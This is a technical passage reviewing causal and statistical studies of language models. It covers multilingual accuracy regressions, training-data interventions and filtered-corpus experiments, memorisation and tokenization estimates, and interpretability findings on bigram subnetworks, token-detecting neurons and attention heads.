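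For a model of about 7 billion parameters with reasoning off, the resource coefficient means that a language with about seven times as many web pages has roughly twice the odds of a correct answer. The coefficient falls to 0.51 at 25 billion parameters and rises to 1.04 at 2 billion. The gap between languages with many and few resources is therefore smaller in larger models, but there is no sign that the same is true of the gap for languages whose grammar is unlike that of English.

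Part of the narrowing could be a ceiling effect, since a model that already scores 97% in English has little room to improve except in other languages. When Enevoldsen and colleagues kept only the 20 model variants that scored below 90% in English, the interaction between resources and size shrank from −0.27 to −0.19 but remained clear.

Resource level varies only between languages, so the regression has 15 values from which to estimate its effect, even though the data contain 1.38 million answers. The standard error for resource level is therefore 0.074, whereas it would be about 0.002 if all the answers were independent. The language term's standard deviation of 0.25, plus the averaged model-by-language variation, gives a standard error of about $0.26/\sqrt{15} \approx 0.07$, close to the published figure.

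### Variation specific to one model in one language

When Enevoldsen and colleagues add the language features to a regression with only model size, the unexplained variance between languages falls by 92%, but the model-by-language variance falls by only 23%. In alternative specifications, the reductions are 89% to 91% and 16% to 20%, respectively. The features therefore predict which languages are hard for models in general much better than which models will do unusually badly in particular languages.

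Predictions for new languages show the same difference. Enevoldsen and colleagues left out each language in turn and predicted its scores from the other 14. The error was 3.2 points for the language's average score and 6.0 for a particular model's score. Adding results on ten templates in the new language reduced the error for a particular model to 4.2 points. Adding only one template raised it to 8.4 points, because one problem is a poor sample of a model's ability.

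The remaining model-by-language variation has a standard deviation of 0.58 in log-odds, or about 14 percentage points for a model near 50% accuracy. *DEPART* finds a smaller spread, 4.4 points on knowledge tests and 5.3 on reasoning tests. It covers different models and tasks, and its regression also includes internal similarity to English, which can explain some differences between models that language features don't.

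The largest exception in the arithmetic study is Apertus-70B, which answered 23% of the English problems correctly, compared with the 75% predicted from its size and the language's features. It averaged 58% in the other languages. On Romanou and colleagues' region-independent questions, the same model scored 51% in English and 41% in the original languages. Apertus is therefore not generally worse in English, and the arithmetic result must depend on the task or the testing method. Formatting is one possible cause, because Enevoldsen and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the model did not put it in the requested box, and compliance varied by language.

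### Where the studies disagree

Romanou and colleagues find no reliable evidence that larger models have a smaller gap between English and the original language, but Enevoldsen and colleagues find that the resource gap narrows with size. Both estimates are in the direction of narrowing, but the interval for $\beta_3$ is too wide to exclude a substantial effect in either direction. Romanou and colleagues' average accuracies on region-independent questions also suggest narrowing. From the smallest to the largest model in their main results, the gap falls from 16.3 to 10.1 points for Llama 3.1, from 16.5 to 13.0 for Aya Expanse, from 9.2 to 4.0 for Gemma 3 and from 9.6 to 7.3 for Qwen 3, but stays at 9.2 for Apertus.

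The multiple-choice format may explain why the regression is less clear. A model that guesses on four-option questions scores 25% in any language, so very weak models show no gap between languages, and the regression includes several models with a billion parameters or fewer. If the gap widens as models rise above guessing and then narrows as they improve further, a single linear interaction will understate the narrowing. The arithmetic problems have no answer options, so guessing does not hide a gap there.

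Enevoldsen and colleagues find a clear negative effect of typological distance, while all three distance coefficients in *DEPART* have intervals that include zero. The main difference is that *DEPART* also controls for language family, script and internal similarity to English, all of which overlap with distance. Adding script to the arithmetic regression barely changed the distance coefficient, so family and internal similarity are more likely reasons for the disagreement, along with the different languages and tests.

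The two studies also measure fertility differently. In the arithmetic data, ordinary fertility correlates with typological distance at 0.8, so Enevoldsen and colleagues used *relative* fertility, the difference between a model's fertility in a language and the average across all models in that language. This removes the overlap, but if a language is hard for every tokenizer, any resulting harm is now attributed to typological distance. Their regression also fits one relative fertility slope for all models. If relative fertility hurts some models and not others, as *DEPART* suggests for ordinary fertility, a common slope near zero could hide the effect.

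### What the regressions cannot separate

A language's resource level, script and translation quality are usually the same for every model in a study, so the scores for that language show only their combined effect. The regression separates these effects by comparing languages, which requires languages that share one property and differ in another. *DEPART* also tried its analysis on text-generation tasks in 12 languages, where nine of the ten scripts were each used by only one language. The regression therefore could not distinguish the effect of the Tamil script from the effect of the Tamil language. Adding the language features raised the standard deviation of the language term from 0.014 to 0.304 instead of lowering it, so $R^2_{\text{ling}}$ was strongly negative.

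Adding more languages does not separate the effects of two properties that always occur together. If languages with little training text also tend to have worse benchmark translations, the coefficient on resources will include some of the harm from bad translation. Enevoldsen and colleagues reduced this risk by having native speakers check every template. When they compared unchecked machine translations with the checked versions in Icelandic, they could not show that the average scores were within one point of each other. They also found that a template's difficulty depends strongly on the language. The template-by-language term has a standard deviation of 0.92, compared with 0.61 for the model-by-language term. This variation could come from unclear wording in one translation or from a problem that is inherently harder to express in that language. Two independent translations of each template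 would help distinguish these causes.

Translation affects Romanou and colleagues' comparison in the other direction, because GPT-5.5 translated their questions into English and nobody fully checked the translations. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 81.1% on region-independent questions in the original languages but 75.5% in English. It would be surprising if Gemini were generally better in other languages than in English, so the translations probably made some questions harder or impossible to answer. Such errors would also lower the open-weight models' English scores, so $\beta_2$ would understate how much those models lose in the original language.

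The resource measures are also only proxies for training data. Common Crawl shows how much text in a language is on the web, not how much a developer used. The developers of a few model families in the arithmetic study have disclosed the English share of their training data, which is about 90% for OLMo, 50% for EuroLLM and 40% for Apertus. The average English advantage follows the same order, at 41.7 points for OLMo 2 and 25.0 for Olmo 3, 7.0 for EuroLLM, and −20.7 for Apertus. Enevoldsen and colleagues caution that these families also differ in post-training and age, so the English share may not be the cause.

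## Testing a correlation by changing the training data

When researchers compare released models, an apparent effect of the training data may come from other choices the developers made. Researchers can get stronger evidence by changing the training data themselves, or by finding cases where it was close to chance which text a model was trained on.

### Conditioning and intervening

A researcher can test how well models learn a pattern from few examples by collecting datasets in which the pattern happens to be rare, or by making it rare. Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues showed in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) that these two methods can give opposite answers. They used artificial languages, each generated by a *probabilistic finite automaton*, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another, where every move produces a symbol.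 They therefore knew the correct probability of each next symbol and could measure a trained network's error exactly.

Their causal diagram has four variables:

$$A \to D \to L \to M, \qquad A \to M.$$

The automaton $A$ generates the dataset $D$, training on $D$ produces the model $L$, and $M$ is the model's performance. $A$ also has a separate arrow to $M$ because performance is measured against the automaton, and some automata are harder to learn than others. The automaton is a confounder because it influences both the dataset and the performance.

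Selecting datasets that happen to have a property $\mathcal{P}$ is called *conditioning*. Giving datasets that property, whichever automaton they come from, is called *intervening* and is written with the operator $do$. If $a$ stands for each kind of automaton, the two average results are

$$\mathbb{E}[M \mid D \in \mathcal{P}] = \sum_a \mathbb{E}[M \mid a, D \in \mathcal{P}]\; P(a \mid D \in \mathcal{P}),$$

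$$\mathbb{E}[M \mid do(D \in \mathcal{P})] = \sum_a \mathbb{E}[M \mid a, D \in \mathcal{P}]\; P(a).$$

Conditioning and intervening differ only in how they weight the automata. Conditioning gives more weight to the automata that tend to produce such datasets, while intervening keeps the original weights.

Suppose half of all automata are simple and half are complex, and simple ones rarely produce the pattern under study.

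| | Few examples | Many examples |
|---|---|---|
| Error on simple automata | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Error on complex automata | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Share of simple automata among the datasets found | 90% | 10% |
| Mean error when conditioning | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Mean error when intervening | 0.50 | 0.25 |

More examples halve the error on both kinds of automaton, yet the datasets that happen to contain more examples have a higher average error.

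Snæbjarnarson and colleagues found a reversal like this when they trained transformers and LSTMs (an older kind of recurrent network) on datasets generated from a sample of 952 automata with 50 states and ten symbols. Without intervention, the error on a symbol at first rose with its number of occurrences in the training data, peaked near 250 occurrences, and then fell. For 97 of the automata, they set the number of occurrences themselves, and the error fell as the number grew. The automata that naturally produced few occurrences were easier to learn.

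A random dataset will almost never contain exactly the required number of occurrences, so the researchers calculate, for each state, the probability of each possible number of occurrences in the rest of the string. Their sampler divides the required total among the strings, then generates each string symbol by symbol, with probabilities that depend on how many occurrences that string still needs.

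The intervention stops the count from depending on the automaton, but other properties of the dataset can still change with the count. For example, strings that pass through a state more often may be longer, so some of the improvement could come from training on more symbols. Changes to natural text have the same problem, since removing documents about a fact also removes everything else in them.

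### Rewriting part of a training run

Earlier studies of whole training corpora had found that models are more likely to know a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when more documents mention both names. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, tested this relationship by changing a short stretch of a model's training and running it again. Their method has five steps:

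1. Choose test items on which the model shows the behaviour of interest.
2. Search a stretch of the training data for documents that match those items.
3. Replace or edit the matching documents.
4. Load the checkpoint from just before that stretch and train on the altered data.
5. Compare the result with a run on the original data.

This requires the training data in its original order, along with checkpoints that include the state of the optimizer (the program that updates the weights). The experiments used OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, for which all of this is public. Each intervention took place early in pretraining and lasted 500 steps for the smaller model or 150 for the larger one.

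For the experiments on facts, Nadkarni and colleagues chose items that the model first answered correctly at the end of the stretch and kept answering correctly until a later checkpoint. Repeating the original training from the same checkpoint gave somewhat different results each time. On multiple-choice tests, these unaltered reruns answered only 78% to 90% of the chosen items correctly, compared with 100% in the original run. The researchers therefore compare the altered runs with the reruns, not with the original checkpoint. Otherwise, a drop of 10 to 22 points caused by selection and chance would look like an effect of changing the data.

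### Facts and co-occurring names

The first experiment used ParaRel, a set of facts that each link two names. Replacing every document that mentioned both names in a chosen fact changed 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents in the stretch of training data. Accuracy on the chosen facts fell at both model sizes and at both points in training, but remained 31 to 67 percentage points above the score for always giving the most common answer to that type of question.

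Conversely, moving documents that mention both names from the next stretch into the current one raised accuracy on facts the model would otherwise have learned later, though not to 100%.

These results support a causal role for co-occurrence, but they do not measure how much of a model's factual knowledge comes from it. An intervention between steps 1,500 and 2,000 affects only the last quarter of the data the model has seen. For the 7-billion-parameter model, 150 steps are at most 7% of that data. Co-occurrences in the earlier data may already have brought the model so close to the right answer that almost any further training was enough. Nadkarni and colleagues mention earlier data and chains of facts across several documents as possible explanations. Estimating the total effect would require altering the data for an entire training run.

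They also tried replacing every document that mentioned *either* name. This stopped the model from learning the chosen facts, but it meant replacing 17% to 44% of the documents. Accuracy on all other facts hardly changed, which they take as evidence that the effect is specific to the chosen facts. However, the model had only just learned the chosen facts, so they were probably more sensitive to disturbance than the rest. A better control would replace the same number of unrelated documents and test the same facts.

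### Questions without two obvious names

Many exam questions cannot be represented by a pair of names. For these, Nadkarni and colleagues used BM25, a search method based on word frequencies, to find the 1,000 documents most relevant to each question and its answer. The table gives accuracy in percent on three multiple-choice tests, where always choosing the most common answer would score 25% to 28%.

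| Test | Model size | Learned items, original data | Learned items, relevant documents removed | Later items, original data | Later items, relevant documents added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1B | 89.8 | 76.0 | 21.3 | 29.1 |
| MMLU | 7B | 84.8 | 46.8 | 13.6 | 53.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 1B | 88.7 | 70.2 | 15.2 | 22.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 7B | 78.0 | 65.3 | 14.9 | 34.5 |
| SciQ | 1B | 89.8 | 48.3 | 20.4 | 47.1 |
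| SciQ | 7B | 80.6 | 50.6 | 11.9 | 59.4 |

"Later items" are those the model originally learned in the next stretch. Reruns score below the baseline on them because items were selected only if the original model had answered them incorrectly.

A second search method, DPR, compares numerical representations of the question and the document. Documents found this way had a smaller effect in every comparison. Adding them even lowered the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on OpenBookQA by 1.6 points, well within the variation between runs. The contrast between the two methods suggests that the effect depends on which documents are replaced as well as how many. On MMLU at 1 billion parameters, for instance, DPR replaced slightly more documents than BM25 (11.1% against 10.2%), but accuracy fell by only 3.8 points, compared with 13.8 for BM25. However, BM25's documents were longer and made up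 17.9% of the tokens, compared with 10.9% for DPR, so part of the difference could come from the amount of text replaced.

Neither method reliably finds documents that contain the answer. GPT-5 classified between 10% and 61% of the matched documents as having enough information to answer the question, depending on the test and search method. Imprecise matching could make the effect of relevant documents look smaller than it is.

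### Pronouns and professions

The same procedure can test where a bias comes from. Each WinoBias sentence contains two professions and a pronoun, and the model must decide which profession the pronoun refers to. Nadkarni and colleagues chose sentence pairs that the model got right when the pronoun matched a gender stereotype and wrong when it did not. In documents that mentioned the relevant professions, they changed every stereotypical pronoun to the other gender, which altered less than 1% of the tokens.

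The accuracy gap between stereotypical and non-stereotypical sentences narrowed at both model sizes, for professions stereotyped as male and for those stereotyped as female. The Pythia team had found a similar effect when they swapped pronouns near the end of training. The new result is based on small samples of 18 to 91 sentence pairs per condition.

The altered documents were skewed in the opposite direction rather than balanced. If a document mentioned a developer, for example, all its male pronouns became female. The experiment therefore shows that pronouns near a profession influence the bias, but not how much bias a model would have after training on balanced text, or whether the effect would last once training on ordinary text resumed.

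### Removing a construction from the corpus

A model may be able to learn a grammatical rule without seeing any sentence that directly demonstrates it. *Filtered-corpus training* tests this by deleting those sentences from the training data. For example, a researcher could delete every sentence in which a phrase separates the subject from its verb, train a model on the rest, and check whether it still gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "the keys to the cabinet".

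In *Finding Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet (2024) applied this method to LSTMs and transformers of similar size. The transformers predicted ordinary text better, but the two architectures did about equally well on tests of the missing constructions. He concludes that language models can generalise from indirect evidence. The result also shows that two models can have different average losses but perform similarly on a particular skill.

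Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, combined filtering with changes to the size and source of the corpus. The argument in their title holds that children hear too little evidence to learn certain rules and must therefore have some innate knowledge of grammar. They tested four groups of rules:

- **Question formation:** A question begins with the auxiliary verb of the main clause, which is not always the first auxiliary in the corresponding statement.
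- **Islands:** A question word cannot refer to a position inside certain kinds of clause, as in the ungrammatical "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?"
- **Binding:** Words like "herself" must refer to a suitable noun in the same clause.
- ***Wanna*:** "Want to" cannot always be shortened, so "Who do you want to laugh?" does not become "Who do you wanna laugh?"

The main corpora imitate what a child might hear and read, with transcribed speech, subtitles and simple stories. They contain 10, 30 or 50 million words, and each size has a filtered and an unfiltered version with the same number of sentences. The filter removed about 0.22% of sentences as direct evidence for question formation and 0.07% as direct evidence for binding. The researchers identified no direct evidence to remove for the other two groups. They also used Wikipedia corpora of the same sizes. For each source, they added a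 100-million-word corpus that had no filtered version.

They trained transformers and LSTMs with three seeds on each of these eleven corpora. Each test item was a pair of sentences, and a model was correct if it assigned the grammatical one a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. Transformers trained on 10 million words of filtered text scored 68% on islands, 56% on question formation, 53% on binding and 78% on *wanna*. The binding score is an average of 61% on one kind of sentence pair and 45% on another, so it is poor evidence that the models had learned the rule.

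### The regression and its coefficients

Yang and colleagues fitted a logistic mixed-effects regression to 148,500 answers for each architecture. In a compact form, it is

$$\operatorname{logit}\pi = \beta_{c,s} + \gamma_s z + u_{\text{seed}} + v_{\text{type}}.$$

$\pi$ is the probability of a correct answer and $z$ is the standardised corpus size. Each combination of rule group $c$ and corpus type $s$ (filtered, unfiltered or Wikipedia) has its own level $\beta_{c,s}$, and each corpus type has its own slope $\gamma_s$. The random effects $u$ and $v$ are for the three seeds and the nine types of sentence pair. The table gives estimates in log-odds, with 95% credible intervals.

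| Effect | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus size, per standard deviation | 0.16 [0.14, 0.17] | 0.10 [0.08, 0.11] |
| Filtered minus unfiltered, overall | 0.04 [0.00, 0.08] | −0.15 [−0.18, −0.11] |
| … on question formation | 0.14 [0.09, 0.18] | 0.06 [0.01, 0.11] |
| … on binding | −0.05 [−0.11, 0.01] | −0.29 [−0.35, −0.23] |
| … on islands | −0.23 [−0.29, −0.17] | 0.05 [−0.01, 0.11] |
| … on *wanna* | 0.31 [0.22, 0.40] | −0.41 [−0.49, −0.32] |
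| Child-like text minus Wikipedia, overall | 0.27 [0.24, 0.30] | 0.49 [0.46, 0.52] |
| … on question formation | −0.26 [−0.31, −0.22] | −0.22 [−0.26, −0.18] |
| … on binding | 0.17 [0.11, 0.22] | 0.06 [0.00, 0.11] |
| … on islands | 0.11 [0.06, 0.16] | 0.37 [0.32, 0.42] |
| … on *wanna* | 1.07 [0.99, 1.14] | 1.74 [1.67, 1.82] |
| Standard deviation of the seed term | 0.03 [0.00, 0.17] | 0.03 [0.00, 0.15] |

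Yang and colleagues label the rows for individual rule groups as interactions. But those rows average to the overall effect in every case, so each appears to show the full effect within its group, not a deviation from the overall effect.

Larger corpora helped only a little. For a transformer near 50% accuracy, increasing the corpus by one standard deviation (about 31 million words) adds 4 percentage points.

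The advantage of child-like text comes almost entirely from *wanna*, which occurs in 0.011% of the sentences in the largest Wikipedia corpus. Averaged over the other three groups, the advantage is 0.01 for transformers and 0.07 for LSTMs. The paper states that child-like data also gave better results on question formation, but its coefficients and accuracy scores show the opposite.

### What the filtering effects mean

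For transformers, filtering has its largest effects on *wanna* and islands. The filter did not target evidence for either, so these effects cannot come from removing direct evidence of those rules. A 5-gram model trained on 50 million words scored 75% on *wanna* with the filtered corpus and 6% with the unfiltered one. The *wanna* test seems very sensitive to small changes in the counts of short word sequences, so it may reveal little about grammar.

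The filter removed direct evidence for only two rule groups, and binding is one of them, but the LSTM coefficient of −0.29 for binding seems to overstate the effect of filtering. The regression gives all rule groups the same slope for corpus size within each corpus type, and the 100-million-word child-like corpus exists only in unfiltered form. LSTM accuracy on binding rose from 60% at 50 million words to 76% at 100 million, far more than the shared slope allows, so the regression attributes part of this rise to the lack of filtering. At the three corpus sizes with both versions, average accuracy was 52.3% with filtering and 54.2% without, a difference of only about 0.08 in log-odds.

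The intervals are also too narrow. The seed term has one value per seed across all eleven corpora, so it can't represent a seed whose effect differs from corpus to corpus, and such effects were considerable. On *wanna*, for instance, the standard deviation between transformers trained on 100 million words of Wikipedia was 23 percentage points. Without a term for each training run, the regression treats a network's answers to hundreds of similar sentence pairs as nearly independent evidence about the corpus.

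In the published averages for the three matched sizes, filtering lowered LSTM accuracy on *wanna* by an average of 7 points. If each training run counts as one observation, a rough 95% interval is −21 to +7 points, so the data are compatible with no effect. The regression's interval for the same effect, however, is far from zero.

The most reliable conclusion is that removing this kind of direct evidence makes little difference at these corpus sizes, which agrees with Jumelet's finding. But the test is weaker than it may seem, because the models performed only slightly above chance on binding and question formation even with the direct evidence present.

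### Using the order of the training data

*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci et al., 2024) uses existing checkpoints to estimate an effect of training data without retraining. It defines memorisation as the causal effect that training on a text has on the model's ability to predict that text. The ideal experiment would train a second model without the text.

Comparing a model's surprisal on the text before and after training on it is not enough, because the model was also becoming better at text in general. A *difference-in-differences* design subtracts this general improvement, which it estimates from texts the model has not trained on:

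$$\hat\tau = \left(\bar\ell^{\,\text{seen}}_{\text{before}} - \bar\ell^{\,\text{seen}}_{\text{after}}\right) - \left(\bar\ell^{\,\text{unseen}}_{\text{before}} - \bar\ell^{\,\text{unseen}}_{\text{after}}\right).$$

Suppose mean surprisal falls from 3.00 to 2.80 nats on the texts in one training batch, and from 3.05 to 2.95 nats on unseen texts over the same period. The estimated memorisation is then 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 nats. The two groups of texts do not need to be equally difficult, because any constant difference in surprisal between them cancels.

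The design relies on *parallel trends*, the assumption that both groups would have improved by the same amount if the model had trained on neither. Random shuffling makes this plausible because it assigns texts to batches by chance. The assumption would fail if, for example, a developer saved the highest-quality text for the end of training and the unseen texts were of ordinary quality. The design also assumes that the model did not benefit from the batch before training on it, as it might if near-copies of the batch's texts appeared earlier.

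Repeating the calculation for different batches and later checkpoints shows how memorisation changes over training. Memorisation was stronger and lasted longer in the larger Pythia models, and it depended on data order and learning rate. The pattern was similar enough across sizes that smaller models could be used to predict memorisation in larger ones. The calculation gives average effects for whole batches, so it does not show whether a model memorised a particular text.

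### Using the vocabulary cut-off

Tokenization presents a similar problem. A word that is a single token may get a higher probability than one split into pieces, but tokenizers usually give single tokens to frequent words, which are easier to predict. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci et al., 2025) separated the effect of tokenization from that of word frequency with a *regression discontinuity* design.

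Many tokenizers build their vocabulary by adding pieces of text in a ranked order until they reach a fixed size $K$. With a limit of 32,000, the piece ranked 32,000th gets its own token and the next one does not, although the two are probably about equally common. The limit is usually a convenient round number that has nothing to do with either piece. If $r$ is a piece's rank and $p$ is the probability the trained model gives to its characters, the effect of having a token is the jump at the cut-off:

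$$\tau = \lim_{r \uparrow K}\mathbb{E}[\log p \mid r] - \lim_{r \downarrow K}\mathbb{E}[\log p \mid r].$$

The assumption, called *continuity*, is that average log-probability would change smoothly with rank if there were no cut-off. Frequency can affect the outcome as long as it does not jump at the cut-off. All the comparisons are within one trained model, so researchers do not need to train another with a different vocabulary.

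In a small model, giving a piece its own token multiplied the probability of its characters by up to 17, a gain of about 2.8 nats. The estimate applies only to pieces near the cut-off, and the effect on very common words could differ. An effect this large would be enough to cause the twelvefold difference between Llama 2 and OLMo 2 on "morrow" in "to-morrow", although those models are much larger.

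## What outside measurements show about components inside the model

Changing the training data can show that a certain text caused a model's behavior, but finding which part of the network is responsible takes experiments on the parts themselves.

### What a good fit leaves open

The argument that outside measurements cannot identify a mechanism has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A study from outside observes the probabilities that a model gives on a finite set of texts.
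2. Different internal procedures can give the same probabilities on those texts.
3. Therefore, even if a formula fits the probabilities perfectly, the network may compute them in another way.

The first premise is true by definition. The second can be true because the tested texts are too uniform. For example, a model that gives "are" a high probability after "the keys to the cabinets" may be matching the verb to its subject or to the nearest noun. Changing "cabinets" to "cabinet" distinguishes the two.

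However, some procedures produce the same predictions on every possible text, so no text can distinguish them. Suppose one network has a single part that raises the correct token's score by 2, and an otherwise identical network has two parts that each raise it by 1. Their predictions always match, but disabling one of these parts lowers the score by 2 in the first network and by only 1 in the second.

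Outside measurements can still rule out many procedures that a model might use. The n-gram regressions by Michaelov and colleagues leave much of the variation unexplained, so a fully trained large model does not predict from frequency, 5-grams and similarity in the simple way their equation describes. The regressions are weaker evidence that the network uses n-grams at all. As the researchers point out, a word that has often followed a sequence is likely to follow it again, so any good predictor's probabilities will resemble n-gram probabilities. They also acknowledge that there is no direct evidence that similarity in meaning plays a causal role in the predictions.

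### Testing for the right reason with pairs of sentences

In *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026) tried to learn more about how models reach their answers while still using only probabilities. They gave pairs of prompts to four models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. The prompts in each pair differ in one or a few *pivotal* words, as in "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". They counted an answer as correct if the model gave the right version a lower perplexity. They also calculated how much of the perplexity difference between the two versions occurred at the pivotal words.

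Prins and colleagues checked the method on lists of nonsense words, where one version of each list contained a single real word. That word accounted for most of the difference, as expected. On a test of ambiguous sentences, the pivotal words sometimes accounted for the whole difference, but on two grammar tests and a test of stereotypes they accounted for at most half. Accuracy did not correlate with this share. The researchers conclude that the models rely partly on cues other than the expected linguistic ones.

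This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because a pivotal word also changes the context for everything after it. One of the ungrammatical sentences is "Amanda was respected by some picture". The word "of" is likely to follow "picture", so a period is more surprising there than after "waitresses". A perfect predictor of English would show this difference too. Prins and colleagues report the periods separately because they can indicate whether the model expected the sentence to continue, but they still treat 100% as the ideal, even though a model using exactly the expected cue could have a share of 50%.

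Changing the cue itself would be a more direct test. If a model predicts "herself" because of the name "Katherine", its preference should weaken when the name is "Alex" and reverse when it is "Peter". That result could rule out a procedure that ignores the name, but it would not show which part of the network connects the name to the pronoun.

### A small part that predicts from one token

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked inside Pythia and GPT-2 models for a part that predicts the next token from the current one alone. They froze the trained weights and learned a *mask*, which multiplies each weight by a number between 0 and 1. They trained the mask $M$ to minimize

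$$\text{CrossEntropy}\big(P(x),\ \text{Model}_M(x)\big) + \lambda\,\frac{\lVert M\rVert_1}{|M|},$$

where $P(x)$ is the bigram distribution for the text $x$. The second term is the average mask value, so a larger $\lambda$ favours smaller subnetworks. During training, the mask values move toward 0 or 1, until each weight is either removed or kept. The mask did not cover the embeddings, which convert tokens to vectors and back, or the normalisation parameters.

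In every model tested, the search found a subnetwork whose surprisals correlated with bigram surprisals at more than 0.95, compared with only 0.58 to 0.74 for the whole models. In Pythia 1B, a subnetwork with 1.4 million of the 805 million masked weights (0.17%) reached a correlation of 0.959. Most of its weights were in feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, and the first of these layers had the largest share.

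This search is so flexible that it might build a bigram predictor instead of finding one already in the model, so Chang and Bergen repeated it on networks with random weights. The table gives correlations with bigram surprisal.

| Model | Whole trained model | Subnetwork, trained weights | Subnetwork, random weights | Subnetwork, random weights but trained embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.690 | 0.964 | 0.787 | 0.965 |
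| Pythia 1B | 0.632 | 0.987 | 0.896 | 0.986 |
| GPT-2 small, retrained | 0.680 | 0.987 | 0.759 | 0.974 |

With trained embeddings, the search found bigram subnetworks in random layer weights that worked almost as well as those in trained weights. The existence of a bigram subnetwork is therefore not evidence that training created it in the layers. These searches did not penalize size, and without a penalty a subnetwork typically keeps about half of the weights. The very small subnetworks are more impressive, but showing that they depend on training would require knowing how small a subnetwork the search can find in random weights with trained embeddings.

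Removing the bigram subnetwork from a trained model severely damaged its predictions and made it repeat one frequent token when generating text. Removing the same number of random weights, spread over the same parts of the network, had almost no effect. Chang and Bergen also searched for small subnetworks that best preserve the full model's predictions. In Pythia 1B, 38% of the bigram subnetwork's weights were also in such a subnetwork, 15 times as many as expected by chance.

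The subnetwork is clearly important, but the damage from removing it does not show that it serves to predict bigrams in the intact model. By Chang and Bergen's definition, removing a part responsible for one behaviour should ideally subtract that behaviour and leave the rest, but here nearly everything failed. The first layer also turns the representation of the current token into something closer to a prediction of the next one, and the subnetwork reproduces this change. If all later processing depends on that step, removing the subnetwork would ruin every prediction, including those that don't involve bigrams.

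Chang and Bergen accept that other weights might reproduce bigrams equally well, and they do not claim that the full model makes a hidden bigram prediction. Even with full access to the weights, finding one part of a model that is sufficient to produce a behavior does not establish which procedure the model uses.

The component results show that a network can still contain the information needed to predict bigrams after its predictions have become less correlated with bigram probabilities. During training, a model's predictions first move toward these probabilities and then away from them, which on its own might suggest that the network discards what it learned about bigrams. In Pythia 1B, the bigram subnetworks were at their best more than 2,000 steps after the whole model's correlation had peaked, and the search could still find them at the end of training. They had become less compact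 by then. With 500,000 weights, the estimated correlation fell from 0.949 at step 4,000 to 0.919 at step 143,000.

### Neurons that respond to particular tokens

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied individual neurons in the feed-forward layers of OPT, a family of transformers with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. These neurons' values are either zero or positive, so it is easy to record when a neuron is active.

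A neuron counted as a token detector if, for some group of at most five tokens, it was active at least 95% of the time when one of them occurred and they accounted for at least 95% of its activity. The largest model had 5,351 such neurons, which together covered more than 10,000 tokens. Most were in the first half of the network. The results for sequences of two and three tokens were similar, with more specialised neurons in larger models.

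Voita and colleagues examined what a neuron contributes by comparing the vector it adds to the network's running representation with the vectors for words in the vocabulary. A neuron that detects "school" raises the scores of "girl", "boy" and "district", all of which can follow "school", and lowers the score of "school" itself. More than 80% of the detectors lower the scores of the tokens that activate them.

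This looks like a bigram rule in a single neuron. But the comparison shows only what the neuron would contribute if later layers passed on its output unchanged. The main analyses do not remove any neurons, so they do not establish how much the final predictions depend on them.

The two studies agree that early feed-forward layers contain much of the information about which token follows which, but they differ on where it is concentrated. Chang and Bergen find that the shift toward the next token occurs mostly in the first layer, earlier than the neuron results suggest. The studies used different models and different methods, and either difference could explain the disagreement. A model's construction can affect the results, since the 350-million-parameter OPT model, which applies normalisation after each block instead of before it, lacked the pattern of specialised neurons found in the other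 sizes.

Larger OPT models have more neurons that detect tokens and short sequences, while the predictions of larger Pythia models move further away from short n-grams. These findings can both be true, because the number of neurons devoted to a pattern does not measure how much they contribute to the final prediction. A large model can have thousands of these neurons and still base most of its predictions on other information.

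### Recall and induction heads

The best-known candidate for the mechanism behind recall is the induction head, which copies what followed a token's earlier occurrence. *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) summarizes the evidence. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues identified these heads by following attention patterns through training. The heads appeared at about the time that models became much better at *in-context learning*, or using information in the prompt. Disabling the heads also impaired in-context learning in models of several sizes and architectures, which suggests that the timing was not a coincidence.

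These results fit the recall gap that Arora and colleagues measured from outside, since architectures without attention did worst where the text repeated a rare word pair. But they do not show that recall requires induction heads, because Okpekpe and Orvieto's tuned Mamba models solved the artificial recall task without any attention heads. High accuracy on repeated pairs is therefore not evidence that a network contains an induction head. It is safer to infer from failure on repeated pairs that a model lacks a working recall mechanism for those texts, whatever parts it contains.

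### Attention heads and ambiguous words

Rivière and Trott's own study, the "marinated lamb" study from the first section, also used contrasting phrases such as "friendly lamb". Human raters had judged how closely related the noun's meanings were in 504 pairs of sentences. For each pair, the researchers measured the distance between a Pythia model's internal vectors for the noun. This distance explained part of the variation in the human ratings, with an $R^2$ of 0.15 for the 14-million-parameter model and 0.52 for the 410-million one, compared with 0.64 for agreement among people.

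They followed each attention head through training and looked for heads whose attention to the first word ("marinated") rose along with $R^2$. In the smallest model, two heads in the third layer stood out. Attention from the best-matching heads accounted for up to 77% of the variation in $R^2$ over training. This is only limited evidence of a link between those heads and $R^2$, because any two quantities that rise during training will correlate. The logarithm of the training step alone accounted for about 85% of the variation in the smallest model.

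New inputs were more informative. When the researchers changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", one of the two heads attended mainly to "of", so it had apparently been attending to whichever word came just before. The other head still attended to "friendly", but neither head consistently attended to the clue when it was a verb, as in "swung the bat". In the 410-million-parameter model, several heads attended to the clue in all these versions.

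The researchers then disabled the heads by zeroing the weights that direct attention, or by resetting them to their values from the first training step. In the smallest model, zeroing the chosen heads' weights reduced the remaining fraction of $R^2$ by 21 percentage points more than doing the same to other heads in the same layer. With the early weights, the difference was 33 points. In the larger model, the extra reduction was less than one point on average, and it was absent in the layer that best matched the human ratings.

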